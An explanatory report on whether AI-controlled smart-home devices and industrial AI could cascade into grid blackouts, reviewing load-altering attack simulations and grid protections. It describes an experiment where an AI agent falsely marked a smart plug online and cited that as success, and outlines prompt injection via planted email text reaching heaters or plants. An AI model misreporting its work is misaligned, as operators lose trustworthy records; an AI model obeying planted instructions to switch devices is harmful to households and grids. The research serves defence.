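# Could AI control of smart-home and infrastructure devices cascade into physical harm to critical systems?

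## How home devices, power grids and industrial controls are connected

Smart-home devices are household appliances and fittings, such as thermostats, water heaters, car chargers and window blinds, that take commands over a network. For years people have controlled them with phone apps or fixed voice phrases. Now AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can take actions through tools as well as produce text, control them too. Similar software is entering power stations, chemical plants and grid control rooms, which run on operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical processes.

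A wrong command to one water heater may waste some electricity or leave someone without hot water. The larger worry is a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each helps to cause the next. It could start with commands to ordinary devices and end in a power grid, a water system or another essential plant. Whether that can happen depends largely on couplings, which are the electrical, digital or commercial links through which a change in one system changes another.

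### From a spoken request to a water heater

Suppose someone tells a smart speaker that they would like a hot bath at nine. The speaker sends the recording to the assistant company's data centre, where an AI model works out what to do. Older assistants needed a phrase close to a stored command. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), a July announcement for device makers, describes how customers can say what they want and the AI assistant Alexa+ matches the request to a device and a feature. In Amazon's example, a parent mentions a dirty football shirt with a cold-wash label, and the assistant picks one of 30 cycles on the washing machine. Amazon says that telling Alexa "it feels too cold" is enough to make it adjust the thermostat. The model chooses the setting, so the setting can be wrong even when the request is reasonable.

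Alexa+ acts through what Amazon calls "experts", bundles of systems, instructions and software interfaces that each handle one kind of task. To control a water heater, it typically sends a short structured instruction specifying the device, temperature and time to the heater manufacturer's cloud service. That service looks up the heater and passes the instruction through the home's internet connection, either directly to the heater or to a hub, a small box that relays it by short-range radio. Some newer devices skip the manufacturer's cloud and take commands directly from the hub. The heater's own circuit board then powers the heating element until the water reaches its target temperature. A separate cut-out breaks the circuit if the water gets dangerously hot, whatever command arrived over the network.

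Different people can issue or alter the command along the way, and some of them can reach far more homes than others.

| Step | Who can issue or change a command | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker or app | Anyone in the household, a visitor within earshot, or an earlier schedule | One home |
| AI assistant | The model, by misreading a request; an outsider whose text the model takes as an instruction; the company, by changing the model | One home, up to every home with the assistant |
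| Manufacturer's cloud | The owner, through the phone app; the manufacturer's staff; a partner company with permission; an intruder with stolen credentials | One device, up to every connected device of the brand |
| Home hub | The household's own automations, or an intruder on the home network | One home |
| Heater | The owner, at the control panel; the manufacturer, through a software update | One heater, up to every heater that takes the update |

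The outsider in the second row would use prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI reads, such as a web page or calendar invitation, so that the AI treats it as an instruction. The partner company in the third row is usually an aggregator, which switches many customers' devices together and sells the combined effect to the grid. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls these fleets of devices virtual power plants, which include rooftop solar panels, electric vehicles, smart thermostats and industrial loads. One of the main facts in dispute is how many megawatts a single aggregator can switch.

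Access within the home is broad by design. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that when a household switches to Gemini for Home, Google's AI assistant, everyone in the home has it immediately and the household cannot switch back to the older assistant. The switch also applies to eligible devices the household buys later, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*.

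### How a grid balances supply and demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. Their output first travels over the transmission network, whose high-voltage lines carry bulk power long distances. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), a security paper about attacks through household devices, gives typical voltages. A power station might generate at 13.8 kV, and transformers raise that to perhaps 500 kV because a higher voltage means a smaller current and smaller losses. Substations near the customers lower the voltage again, and the distribution network delivers the power within a limited area. A fault on a distribution line may cut power to a few streets or a town, while problems on the transmission network can spread across a region.

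Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, shows whether supply and demand are balanced. The standard is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and much of the rest of the world. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference text from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, treats each of the continent's four main grids as one machine whose generators turn in step. The machine slows and frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand. A heater that comes on in Atlanta therefore slows generators in Minnesota, though by far too little to measure.

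Several mechanisms correct a mismatch between electricity supply and demand, at different speeds. Inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators, immediately slows any change in frequency. This effect lasts only a few seconds (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020, *Inertia and the Power Grid*), but it gives governors, the automatic speed controls in power stations, time to open their valves and raise output. Over the following minutes, central computers adjust selected generators to return frequency to normal, and operators call on spare capacity they keep in reserve. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not add inertia by default, but these electronics can respond many times faster than a steam valve. Denholm and colleagues argue that this speed also reduces how much inertia a grid needs.

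Grid operators size their reserves by the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any single component. In NERC's analogy, a town that runs its own water supply needs standby pumps with as much capacity as its largest working pump. If neighbouring towns join their pipes, they can share standby pumps, and the failure of one pump lowers the water level less. Utilities connected their grids for much the same reason.

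The N-1 rule also helps gauge the danger from home devices. If somebody switched on enough heaters at once, the grid would be as short of power as after losing a large power station, and operators hold reserves for roughly that. The comparison is rough because a power station fails once and in one place, whereas the heaters may be spread across the network or concentrated in one part of it, and whoever controls them can switch them again a minute later.

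If reserves fall short and frequency drops too low, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a process called load shedding. According to Denholm and colleagues, the relays act at 59.3 Hz in Texas and at 59.5 Hz across most of the rest of the country, so a drop of about one per cent is enough. In the western grid, some generators disconnect if frequency rises past about 60.5 Hz, so switching off a great many devices together disturbs the grid too. Jones, Sibhat and colleagues (2025) note in *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts* that most and possibly all North American planning bodies still follow a load-shedding strategy that engineers devised after the north-eastern blackout of 1965, although the equipment on the grid has changed immensely in the past 20 years.

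### How operational technology runs a plant

At a pumping station, a sensor measures the level in a tank. A programmable logic controller compares the reading with a target and starts or stops the pump. These controllers are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves, breakers and motors. Operators watch the level on a screen and can change the target there. Engineers write the controller's program on another computer and load it when the process changes. An independent safety system brings the process to a safe state whatever the main controller commands, for instance by closing a feed valve before a vessel bursts.

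Electricity substations follow the same pattern. Shekari and colleagues list circuit breakers, protective relays that detect faults, voltage and current sensors, and terminal units that report to a distant control centre. The network that carries those reports and the centre's commands is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

The harm an intruder or a faulty AI agent could do in a plant depends on which part it reaches. With access to an operator's screen, it can do roughly what an operator can, within the limits set by the controller's program. Access to the engineering computer is more serious, because a new program can remove those limits. If the safety system is truly separate, it can still prevent a bad program from bursting a vessel. A water heater has the same arrangement, with the thermostat as the controller and the cut-out as the safety system.

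### Four routes from the home to a critical system

Home devices affect the grid most directly through the electricity they use. Heaters and chargers draw power from the same generators as everything else, so switching a large enough group of them together changes the frequency of the whole grid. The disturbance travels through the power lines, so a utility would remain exposed even if it disconnected its control room from the internet. Engineers call the deliberate version a load-altering attack. Shekari and colleagues note that most earlier attacks on power systems, including the one that blacked out part of Ukraine, targeted central control systems instead. Chargers on a single street can also overload its transformer while barely changing the national frequency.

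An intruder who attacks industrial controls over a network uses the home device, or the laptop beside it, only to reach a network that holds controllers. Once there, the intruder needs to control one pump or breaker rather than a hundred thousand heaters. Plant engineers try to block this path by dividing industrial networks into zones joined only by controlled links.

Homes and utilities may also depend on the same cloud provider. The models behind Alexa+ run on Bedrock, a service in Amazon's cloud. Industry EMEA reports that One Grid Operation, a Norwegian company that will run control rooms for two grid owners, plans to put several of its applications in Amazon's cloud and is adopting software to manage batteries and electric vehicles. A failure in Amazon's cloud could in principle disrupt both homes and utilities. However, the two would not necessarily share machines, since cloud companies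 split their services across separate regions, and the Norwegian company intends to keep the main control system for its distribution lines on its own premises.

The newest route between home devices and industrial controls is a single AI agent with access to both. Many AI products now connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and Amazon is adopting it for the services that plug into Alexa+. Inductive Automation, which makes the plant-control software Ignition, has released an early module for the same standard. Its announcement lists live plant readings, databases and configuration among the things AI systems could reach. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the module contains no ready-made tools. Engineers write the scripts that an AI model can run, so they decide whether the model may only read a tank level or also change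 it. About 75% of the early users who answered the company's survey connect Claude Desktop, a general-purpose assistant that can also have access to a person's email and files. If the same assistant were given a home-automation tool, instructions planted in an email could reach both the heater and the plant. Most early users wanted it for less risky work, with around 80% seeking help with writing scripts and building screens.

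### Causes and outcomes

Any of these routes can carry a problem that starts as an attack, an error or a matched response. In an attack, someone intends harm. In an error, a person, program or model issues a command that nobody wanted, as when an assistant mistakes a remark about the weather for a request. In a matched response, many devices or agents do the same thing at the same moment because they share a setting, signal or model. For example, ten thousand heaters might all start the minute a cheap night tariff begins, exactly as their owners intended. Stronger passwords help against attacks but not matched responses, so the causes need separate treatment even where the electrical effect is identical.

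The outcomes also differ in kind: a device fault at home, an outage, and lasting damage or injury. One does not always lead to the next. Load shedding deliberately causes an outage to prevent equipment damage and a wider collapse, and an agent could injure a frail person without any outage by turning off their heating in winter. A simulation in which frequency falls far enough to disconnect customers is evidence about outages, but it does not show that transformers burn out or that people die.

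### What AI can act on in late 2026

Home assistants already control equipment without a person approving each setting. Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of devices and services, and Amazon says customers who upgrade use their smart-home devices nearly 50% more in the first month and set up twice as many automatic routines. The first brands to use Amazon's new toolkit, still in preview, include Whirlpool, Bosch, the lock maker Yale, and Moen Flo, whose products can shut off a home's water. Google's Gemini for Home is in early access in 20 countries, and its smart-home controls are free.

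AI's role in industry is more mixed, and an early case gave it the most direct control. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted an AI that learns by trial and error, after the AI had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. It sets only two valves, which the plant's ordinary control system had struggled to optimise, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Operators had been adjusting them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, and engineers trained the AI on a simulator before letting it control the column. The equipment maker GE Vernova sells software that automatically tunes some gas turbines and steam boilers, according to Shah (2026) in *GE Vernova Electrification Software Named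 a Leader*.

AI can also write the programs that control equipment such as valves. Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent, on sale since April, writes code for programmable logic controllers, configures devices and tests its own work (Siemens, 2026). More than 600,000 users of the company's engineering software can now obtain it, but this is the number of potential users, not of plants running its code. Unlike a bad spoken command, a mistake in this code could sit unnoticed in a controller until the conditions that trigger it occur.

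Grid control rooms have been more cautious. GE Vernova's grid AI mostly forecasts demand, prepares for storms and inspects lines, and Shah describes the planned additions, such as an assistant for operators, as decision support. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, likewise proposes a chatbot to help control room staff. Local networks show signs of moving towards automatic action. In June, GE Vernova (2026) published a paper on systems that isolate a fault and restore supply in seconds rather than minutes. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations, and operators preferred to keep it in an advisory role. Record-keeping seems to lag behind even this limited use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said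 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

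## The case that many home devices, switched together, could black out a grid

For more than a decade, security researchers and power engineers have argued that someone who controlled enough household appliances could black out a region without access to a grid control room. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) developed this argument systematically in *BlackIoT* and tested it on simulated grids.

The argument is that high-power devices are online in large numbers, and one party can gain control of many of them. If that party switches enough of them at once, the change in demand exceeds what the grid's planners allowed for. Grid operators can neither see which devices are responsible nor disconnect them, and the attacker can try again, even while the operators are restoring power.

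### Why its supporters find it plausible

A water heater draws about 5 kW, an oven 4 kW and an air conditioner 1 kW, according to figures that Soltan and colleagues took from one manufacturer's product range. They used an estimate that 17.5 million North American homes had a smart thermostat in 2018. If each thermostat controlled two air conditioners, the total load would be 35 GW, equal to 7% of peak winter demand in the United States. This is an upper limit, because it covers a continent with four main grids and assumes that the attacker controls every thermostat. Heat pumps and car chargers have since added to the load connected to the internet. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem*, expect such appliances to last ten years or more, and warn that many connected devices get no regular security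 updates.

An attacker could take over devices one at a time. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders, grew to about 600,000 machines within months. Switching that many water heaters at once could change demand by 3,000 MW, which Soltan and colleagues compare to the largest nuclear plant in service. Unlike Mirai's devices, which could be anywhere in the world, the heaters would all have to be on the same grid.

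An attacker may find it quicker to take over a company that already controls the devices. The UK government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, proposes security duties for any organisation able to control 300 MW or more of smart appliances. In its hypothetical example, a firm managing about 500 MW suffers a malware attack, its systems fail, and its customers' demand suddenly drops. Rooftop solar panels raise the same concern on the supply side. The consultancy DNV judged that an attacker controlling 3 GW of solar capacity could seriously affect Europe's grid, and found that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over that amount, according to SolarPower Europe's summary, *New report* (2025). The Danish cybersecurity centre SektorCERT reported that small private installations are especially exposed, according to Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas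 väg in i elnätet* (2026).

Recent attacks show that outsiders can control many machines at once. In October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets and independent shops and raised temperatures sharply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cyberattacks Target Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Across Europe* (2026). In early November, officials were still trying to understand what had happened, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). These were commercial machines, probably linked more closely to a maintenance contractor than to any home assistant, but the attackers reached hundreds of sites that had only their cooling equipment in common.

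The amount of power an attacker would need to control depends on the grid. Lakshminarayana and colleagues put the dangerous amount at hundreds of megawatts. For continental Europe, *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) repeats an estimate that an attacker would need between 2 and 3.5 times the reserve the grid keeps to contain frequency changes. That would lower the frequency by 1 Hz, at which point load shedding begins.

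Supporters also argue that the N-1 rule prepares operators for the wrong event. When demand rises in many towns at once, power flows down different lines than it does after the loss of one power station of the same size. Physical laws determine how power divides among the lines, and no valve keeps a line from carrying more than is safe. When a line overloads, a relay disconnects it to protect it. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, so a grid can have enough generation and still lose lines one after another. A local problem can spread a long way. Soltan and colleagues point to the blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by an attack but began with trouble in Ohio and spread to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

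Grid operators can manage very large swings in demand when they expect them. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite England's win over Germany at Euro 2020, when British demand rose by about 1 GW at half-time and 1.6 GW after the final whistle. In April 2020, demand in India fell by 31 GW when the government asked people to switch off their lights to show solidarity. Forecasters expected both events, and power plants were ready to compensate. An attacker would give no warning and could switch devices faster than football viewers turn on their kettles.

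Operators would struggle to trace the switching once it starts, because they see total demand rather than individual heaters. A household that notices a change may mistake it for the thermostat's normal behaviour. Lakshminarayana and colleagues add that utilities monitor their local distribution networks poorly and have no direct access to most data from the devices. An operator can cut off a neighbourhood, but that also cuts off everyone there who is uninvolved in the attack.

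An attacker would lose little by failing, because the same devices would still be available the next day. Soltan and colleagues worry most about repeated attacks after a blackout, when operators restart the grid in small separate sections, called islands, and join them once each is stable. An island has little inertia, so a sudden rise in demand that the whole grid would absorb can black it out again. Soltan and colleagues also argue that the attacker doesn't need to know the grid's layout, although Shekari and colleagues later studied attackers who do know it.

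No such attack is known to have happened. In 2023, Lakshminarayana and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that had changed demand by even several megawatts. In September 2026, Zorz wrote in *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* that nothing like a mass takeover of grid batteries had happened yet. The evidence that such an attack could cause a blackout therefore comes from simulations.

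### What happened in the simulated grids

Soltan and colleagues studied five disturbances of three types: those that destabilise frequency, overload lines, or only make electricity more expensive. They measured each attack's size in hijacked air conditioners per megawatt of the grid's total demand. At 1 kW per air conditioner, ten per megawatt amount to a 1% change in demand.

| Disturbance | Air conditioners per MW of total demand | Result in simulation |
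|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise or fall in demand | 200–300 | All generators disconnect |
| Sudden rise during a restart | 100–200 | The grid returns to blackout |
| Rise or shift in demand that overloads lines | 4–10 | Lines fail in sequence, with up to 86% of demand lost |
| Overload of lines between neighbouring grids | 10–15 | The connecting lines fail |
| Slow rise that uses up cheap generation | 30–50 | Operating costs rise by up to about 20% |

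The researchers ran the frequency tests in PowerWorld, a commercial simulator common in the industry, on a standard teaching model that roughly represents the western US grid. The model has nine junctions, three generators and 315 MW of demand. When demand rose by about 30%, frequency fell below 58.2 Hz, the protective relays disconnected every generator, and the simulated grid shut down in less than ten seconds. The researchers calculated that switching on about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters would cause such a rise. A sudden fall in demand of about 20% also shut the grid down, because frequency rose too high. When demand rose by 20%, the outcome depended on how much inertia they gave the generators.

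The figure of 18,000 water heaters applies to a model with about as much demand as a medium-sized city, and a real grid is far larger. If the same ratio held for Poland's 21 GW of demand, the attacker would need 4 to 6 million air conditioners.

The small model was more fragile during a restart. Soltan and colleagues split it into two islands, brought both to 60 Hz, and then raised demand before reconnecting them. Adding 30 MW at each of the three loads blacked out the grid again. With 20 MW at each, the result depended on how much extra power the generators could supply.

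Causing line failures took far fewer devices in simulation, and the model was much more detailed. The team used MATPOWER, an open-source program that calculates how power divides among lines, to simulate Poland's transmission network at its summer peak in 2008, with 3,120 junctions and 3,693 lines. They raised demand by 1% everywhere, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, and had generators supply the extra power in proportion to their size. Lines then failed in five rounds, after which 263 lines were out and 86% of demand had no power. Shifting demand between places without raising the total caused almost as large an outage, with changes adding up to only about 80 MW.

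In the 2004 Polish network, the same 1% rise caused one line to fail and nobody lost power. A 10% rise caused 11 line failures and a 46% outage, which is serious but well short of the 2008 result. The researchers suggest that the lines in the 2008 data were already loaded closer to their limits. The 2008 result therefore describes one network in one condition, and a grid with more spare line capacity might need a disturbance at least ten times as large for a comparable outage.

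Soltan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only public data, which may not represent other grids. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, so they are poorly suited to causing a sudden jump in demand. Most important, the simulations did not fully include the controls that limit damage after a first failure, such as load shedding, so the cascades may show only the worst case. In the frequency test, generators disconnected at 58.2 Hz, well below the level at which load shedding starts on real American grids. Critics have since based their argument on the incomplete modeling of these controls.

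### Repeated switching on a grid scaled to Sweden

Newer research looks at devices that already change their consumption on request, such as heat pumps, car chargers and large batteries. Aggregators control many of these devices, so an attacker who broke into one aggregator could take over hundreds or thousands of them. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) sorts the possible attacks into four classes. A static attack raises or lowers demand, or the power that batteries supply, and leaves it there. A switching attack makes the same change and then reverses it. A periodic attack repeats the switching, and a combination attack alternates between pushing the grid's frequency down and pushing it up.

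The researchers ran all four in PowerWorld on the nine-junction model Soltan and colleagues had used, but scaled to Sweden's 50 Hz grid. They checked the model against three real losses of supply in Sweden, equal to 8%, 9.4% and 12% of average generation. The lowest simulated frequencies were close to the recorded ones, but the simulated grid recovered in about 12 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds in reality.

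A 12% rise in demand lowered grid frequency to 49.17 Hz before it settled at 49.8 Hz, and a 12% fall raised it to 50.88 Hz. Frequency generally changed in proportion to the power switched. Reversing an 8% change did not move frequency further from 50 Hz than the original change had, but it quickly swung frequency from one side of 50 Hz to the other. Repeating the cycle for 10,000 seconds did not enlarge the swings. Combination attacks reached 51.11 Hz, more than twice the deviation of periodic attacks, because they moved demand both above and below its starting level.

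This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Lakshminarayana and colleagues that repeated switching can bring down a grid with less power than a single change would need. The Swedish simulation cannot settle the question, because it left out the limits on individual lines and the relays that disconnect equipment, through which a swing in frequency might become a cascade.

Myrén and colleagues also compared the attacks with Sweden's reserves. They assumed that an attacker used 1,000 MW of large batteries, their estimate for 2025, to push frequency up. With no allowance for reserves, frequency reached 50.40 Hz. When they subtracted the 782 MW of reserves available to counter such a rise and simulated the remaining 218 MW, frequency stayed within its normal range of 49.9 to 50.1 Hz. This method overstates the defence because it assumes that reserves respond instantly. It may also count the reserves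 twice, since the researchers had matched the model to real incidents in which reserves were already operating.

Myrén and colleagues conclude that Sweden had enough flexible capacity in 2025 for an attack to disrupt the national grid, and that growth by 2030 will make such an attack easier. They estimate that capacity at 1,747 MW, enough to repeat the two smaller losses of supply but not the largest, and an attacker would need nearly all of it. The disruption also falls short of collapse, because they put the points at which large power stations disconnect at 47.5 and 52 Hz, and none of the frequency peaks or troughs they report reached either limit.

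### What an AI agent would add

In 2018, Soltan and colleagues treated home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as another system an attacker could break into. An AI agent changes the argument because it can not only pass on commands but also decide what to do with the devices.

The first change is that an attack might need fewer people. Myrén and colleagues say that large-scale switching would take considerable coordination, because the devices come in many types and are controlled through different companies' services. An agent could do part of that work. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) connected nine AI models to Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, and gave them more than 90 tools. The homes and their devices, including car chargers and water heaters, were simulated. The agents had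 to prepare for a power cut, manage the home during it and restore everything afterwards. One agent sent a command in the wrong format and got it right on its third attempt. An ordinary script would have stopped at the first error unless a programmer had planned for it.

Agents could also adjust devices continuously. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*, describe a dynamic load-altering attack, in which the attacker changes demand in response to live measurements of grid frequency. This requires more of the attacker than making a single change, but *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) warns that it can do much more harm, including disconnecting generators. AI may add little here, because frequency moves within seconds and simple control software can follow it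 at that speed. By comparison, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez allowed their agents up to 30 steps and 600 seconds per task. A language model seems better suited to planning over hours, or to writing the control software, than to reacting to each swing in frequency.

The most distinctive risk an AI assistant adds is legitimate access. A household gives its assistant permission to run the heater, so someone who can influence the assistant doesn't need to steal a password. The manufacturer's cloud receives a valid command from a customer's account, and security checks that look for intruders may find nothing wrong. An agent can also make device records unreliable without any attacker. In one run, a model could not reconnect a smart plug for a television, so it sent a message marking the plug as online and later cited that status as proof of success. An operator who relied on such records during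 an attack could be misled about which devices were working.

The same experiment shows a difficulty with using agents to switch many devices at once. Given identical starting instructions, the models corrected between 20% and 96% of the planted faults, and some only described what they should do. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not test the most capable commercial models, which might be more consistent. But an attacker who wants to turn on every heater at the same second would do better to send a plain command from the manufacturer's cloud than a request that thousands of agents each interpret separately.

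## The case that grid protections would contain the damage

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) simulated the kind of attack described in *BlackIoT* (Soltan et al., 2018) on a much larger grid and included the protections that the earlier paper had largely left out. Some customers lost power, but the grid as a whole never blacked out.

Their work is the main support for the view that hijacked devices could harm a grid without bringing it down. The wider case also includes the arguments that a national catastrophe would take far more organisation than switching heaters on and off, and that automated batteries and appliances can steady a grid as well as disturb it.

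### Why the earlier simulations overstated the cascade

Soltan and colleagues tested frequency on one model grid and line failures on another, so in their tests a change in frequency could not affect the lines. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between the two calculations. It first simulates the seconds after the disturbance, when frequency moves and relays may disconnect customers or generators. If the grid settles, the program calculates the resulting voltages and line currents. If any of these would trip a relay, it removes the affected line, generator or load and returns to the first step. It stops when nothing more disconnects, or when it cannot find a stable state, which the researchers treat as a blackout.

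Raising demand 15% everywhere on the nine-junction model produced different results depending on what the simulation included. When it covered only line currents and removed any line above its rated capacity, one line failed. When it covered only frequency and left out load shedding, frequency fell below 58 Hz and every generator disconnected two seconds later. When it included load shedding, relays cut off 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz and a further 10% at 58.9 Hz. Frequency then recovered, the overloaded line dropped back within its limit, and every generator stayed connected. The customers behind those relays lost power, but nobody had to restart the whole grid, which can take days.

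The treatment of overloaded lines matters too. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as its current exceeded its rating. A real line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree, but it usually keeps carrying power for a while. Huang and colleagues took the delay from a relay manufacturer's formula:

T = 0.14 × Tp / ((I / Ith)^0.02 − 1)

Here T is the time in seconds before the relay opens, I is the current, Ith is the current at which the relay starts timing, and Tp is a setting that the grid operator chooses. The researchers set Ith at twice the line's limit and Tp at 0.05. With these settings, a line carrying three times its limit disconnects after about 0.9 seconds, and one carrying 2.2 times its limit disconnects after about 3.7 seconds. A line at 1.9 times its limit stays in service indefinitely. This favors the grid, because the model omits the risk that an overloaded line will sag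 into a tree. Real lines probably behave somewhere between the two sets of assumptions.

### Results on a real regional grid

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions and about 82 GW of demand. The grid's operator worked with them on condition that they kept the grid's name and layout confidential. They took the protection settings from Texas and assumed that the devices were spread evenly across the grid and that the attacker switched them all at the same instant.

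| Sudden change in demand | Equivalent in air conditioners | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Frequency falls to 59.875 Hz and no protection acts |
| 10% rise | More than 8 million | Relays disconnect 5% of demand; no further lines overload |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays disconnect up to 25% of demand; regions drift to different frequencies |
| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency returns to nearly 60 Hz |

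The first result contradicts the most alarming one from Poland, where a 1% rise in demand left 86% of the load without power. The Polish figure surprised Huang and colleagues because of the N-1 rule. Texas, for example, always holds at least 2,700 MW in reserve to cover the simultaneous loss of two nuclear units, and 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. They concluded that the Polish model probably did not meet the rule even before demand rose.

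Huang and colleagues then tried to defeat the protections by reversing the attack. After a rise in demand had triggered load shedding, the attacker cut demand by about twice as much, hoping to push frequency high enough to disconnect generators. Frequency levelled off at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators on this grid disconnect immediately, so they counted the attack as a failure. But generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so something would still have had to bring the frequency down within that time.

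An attacker might instead repeat the attack until the relays had no customers left to disconnect. In Texas, relays can shed 25% of demand, and each 10% attack used up 5%, so this would take at least five rounds. The attacker would also lose some devices in every round, because a heater in a disconnected street has no power. Huang and colleagues left open whether such an attack could work.

The grid began to break apart only in the test with a 30% rise. Areas with plenty of generation recovered while others kept slowing down, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as islands that are more vulnerable to the next fault. The outcome after that is the least certain part of their study. When the simulation ended, the frequencies had stopped diverging but had not come back together, and the model lacked the relays that disconnect a generator once it falls out of step.

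In their 2019 study, Huang and colleagues assumed that the protections work as intended, though they acknowledge that real blackouts have started when one wrongly set device failed to act. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) agrees that running a grid by the N-1 rule makes it somewhat resilient to these attacks, but objects that the 2019 study covered only a few levels of demand and a few attack patterns, all of them evenly spread.

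### Switching concentrated in weak areas

Shekari and colleagues, whose team included one of the 2019 researchers, tested the effects of uneven switching. They used a standard model of the New England grid with 39 junctions, 10 generators and about 6,100 MW of demand, and included more types of protective relay than Huang and colleagues had.

The two studies agree that evenly spread switching rarely causes a blackout. Even with 500,000 devices, it did so in fewer than 4% of one team's simulated cases. If those devices drew 3 kW each, as in that team's later tests, they would have added about a quarter to the grid's demand.

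Switching concentrated in weak areas was far more effective. With 150,000 devices available, two versions of the attack scored 67% and 91%. Generators elsewhere raised their output, but long lines could not deliver enough of it to the weak area. Voltage there collapsed within seconds and the failure spread. Load shedding didn't help much because it disconnected customers evenly across the grid, so most of the reduction in demand came outside the weak area. When Shekari and colleagues changed the relays to disconnect customers first where voltage was falling fastest, the attack's score dropped sharply.

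Shekari and colleagues call the two percentages success rates, but they appear to be a combined score that also reflects how many of the workable opportunities the attacker found, so they may not be the share of attempts that ended in a blackout. The attack also depended on good information. A 5% error in the attacker's figures for local supply and demand lowered the better version's score by about 26%. Choosing places at random would almost never have worked, since only five or six of the 9,139 possible groups of three junctions gave reasonable results.

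The choice of test grid also matters. In *Confronting the Threat*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza Domingo and colleagues (2023) simulated concentrated attacks on the New England model and on a simplified European grid with 15,565 MW of demand. Their attacker knew nothing about the grid's weak points, so each simulation targeted three random junctions at peak demand. They counted an attack as successful if it caused any relay to disconnect customers or generators, a much lower threshold than a blackout.

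On the New England model, attacks using 150,000 devices succeeded about 10% of the time, and those using 200,000 succeeded every time. On the European model, even attacks using 500,000 devices succeeded only about 30% of the time in two of its three areas and about 10% in the third. The difference in size does not explain this gap, because at 3 kW each, 200,000 devices equal 9.8% of demand in the New England model and 500,000 equal 9.6% in the European one. The New England model seems unusually easy to disturb, and Shekari and colleagues' high scores come from that model and an even smaller one.

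The 2019 conclusion therefore holds for evenly spread switching on a grid that meets the N-1 rule and has working load shedding. In that case customers lose power in a controlled way, and a full blackout is unlikely even when the attacker controls a tenth of demand. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that a blackout would be very hard to cause by any switching of devices. Concentrated switching can defeat the standard protections in at least some model grids, and nobody has published a comparable test on a detailed model of a real grid. A faulty command from an appliance maker's cloud would usually be closer to the even case than the concentrated one, because it would reach customers wherever they live.

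In a later paper, *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan and colleagues describe ways to set each generator's output so that no line overloads after an attack of a given size, or so that operators can quickly clear any overload.

In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18 grid experts and found that they disagreed about several well-studied threats, including attacks through home devices. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers work, the experts' average confidence was below 25% on many of their estimates. The team traced much of the disagreement to modelling choices, such as using test grids that can't withstand the loss of a single component (the N-1 rule) and simulators that leave out load shedding, which cuts power to some customers to keep the grid stable. On more realistic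 grid layouts, attacks through home devices were much less feasible and needed far more devices.

The same modelling corrections that lowered the estimated danger from attacks through household appliances raised it for attacks on the grid's own equipment. Singer and colleagues simulated a grid already in an emergency and found that an intruder who took over substation circuit breakers might need far fewer substations to cause a failure than earlier work had suggested.

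### How much organisation a national catastrophe would take

A blackout can be serious without being a national catastrophe. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that does $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 of damage per person per day.

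No cyberattack on a grid has come close to causing the 700 million person-days of lost supply in GovAI's scenario. Huang and colleagues report that intruders disconnected 30 substations in Ukraine in December 2015, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for three hours, or roughly 28,000 customer-days. Since one customer account often serves several people, the scenario is about 10,000 times larger, which matches GovAI's own comparison with the worst attack on record.

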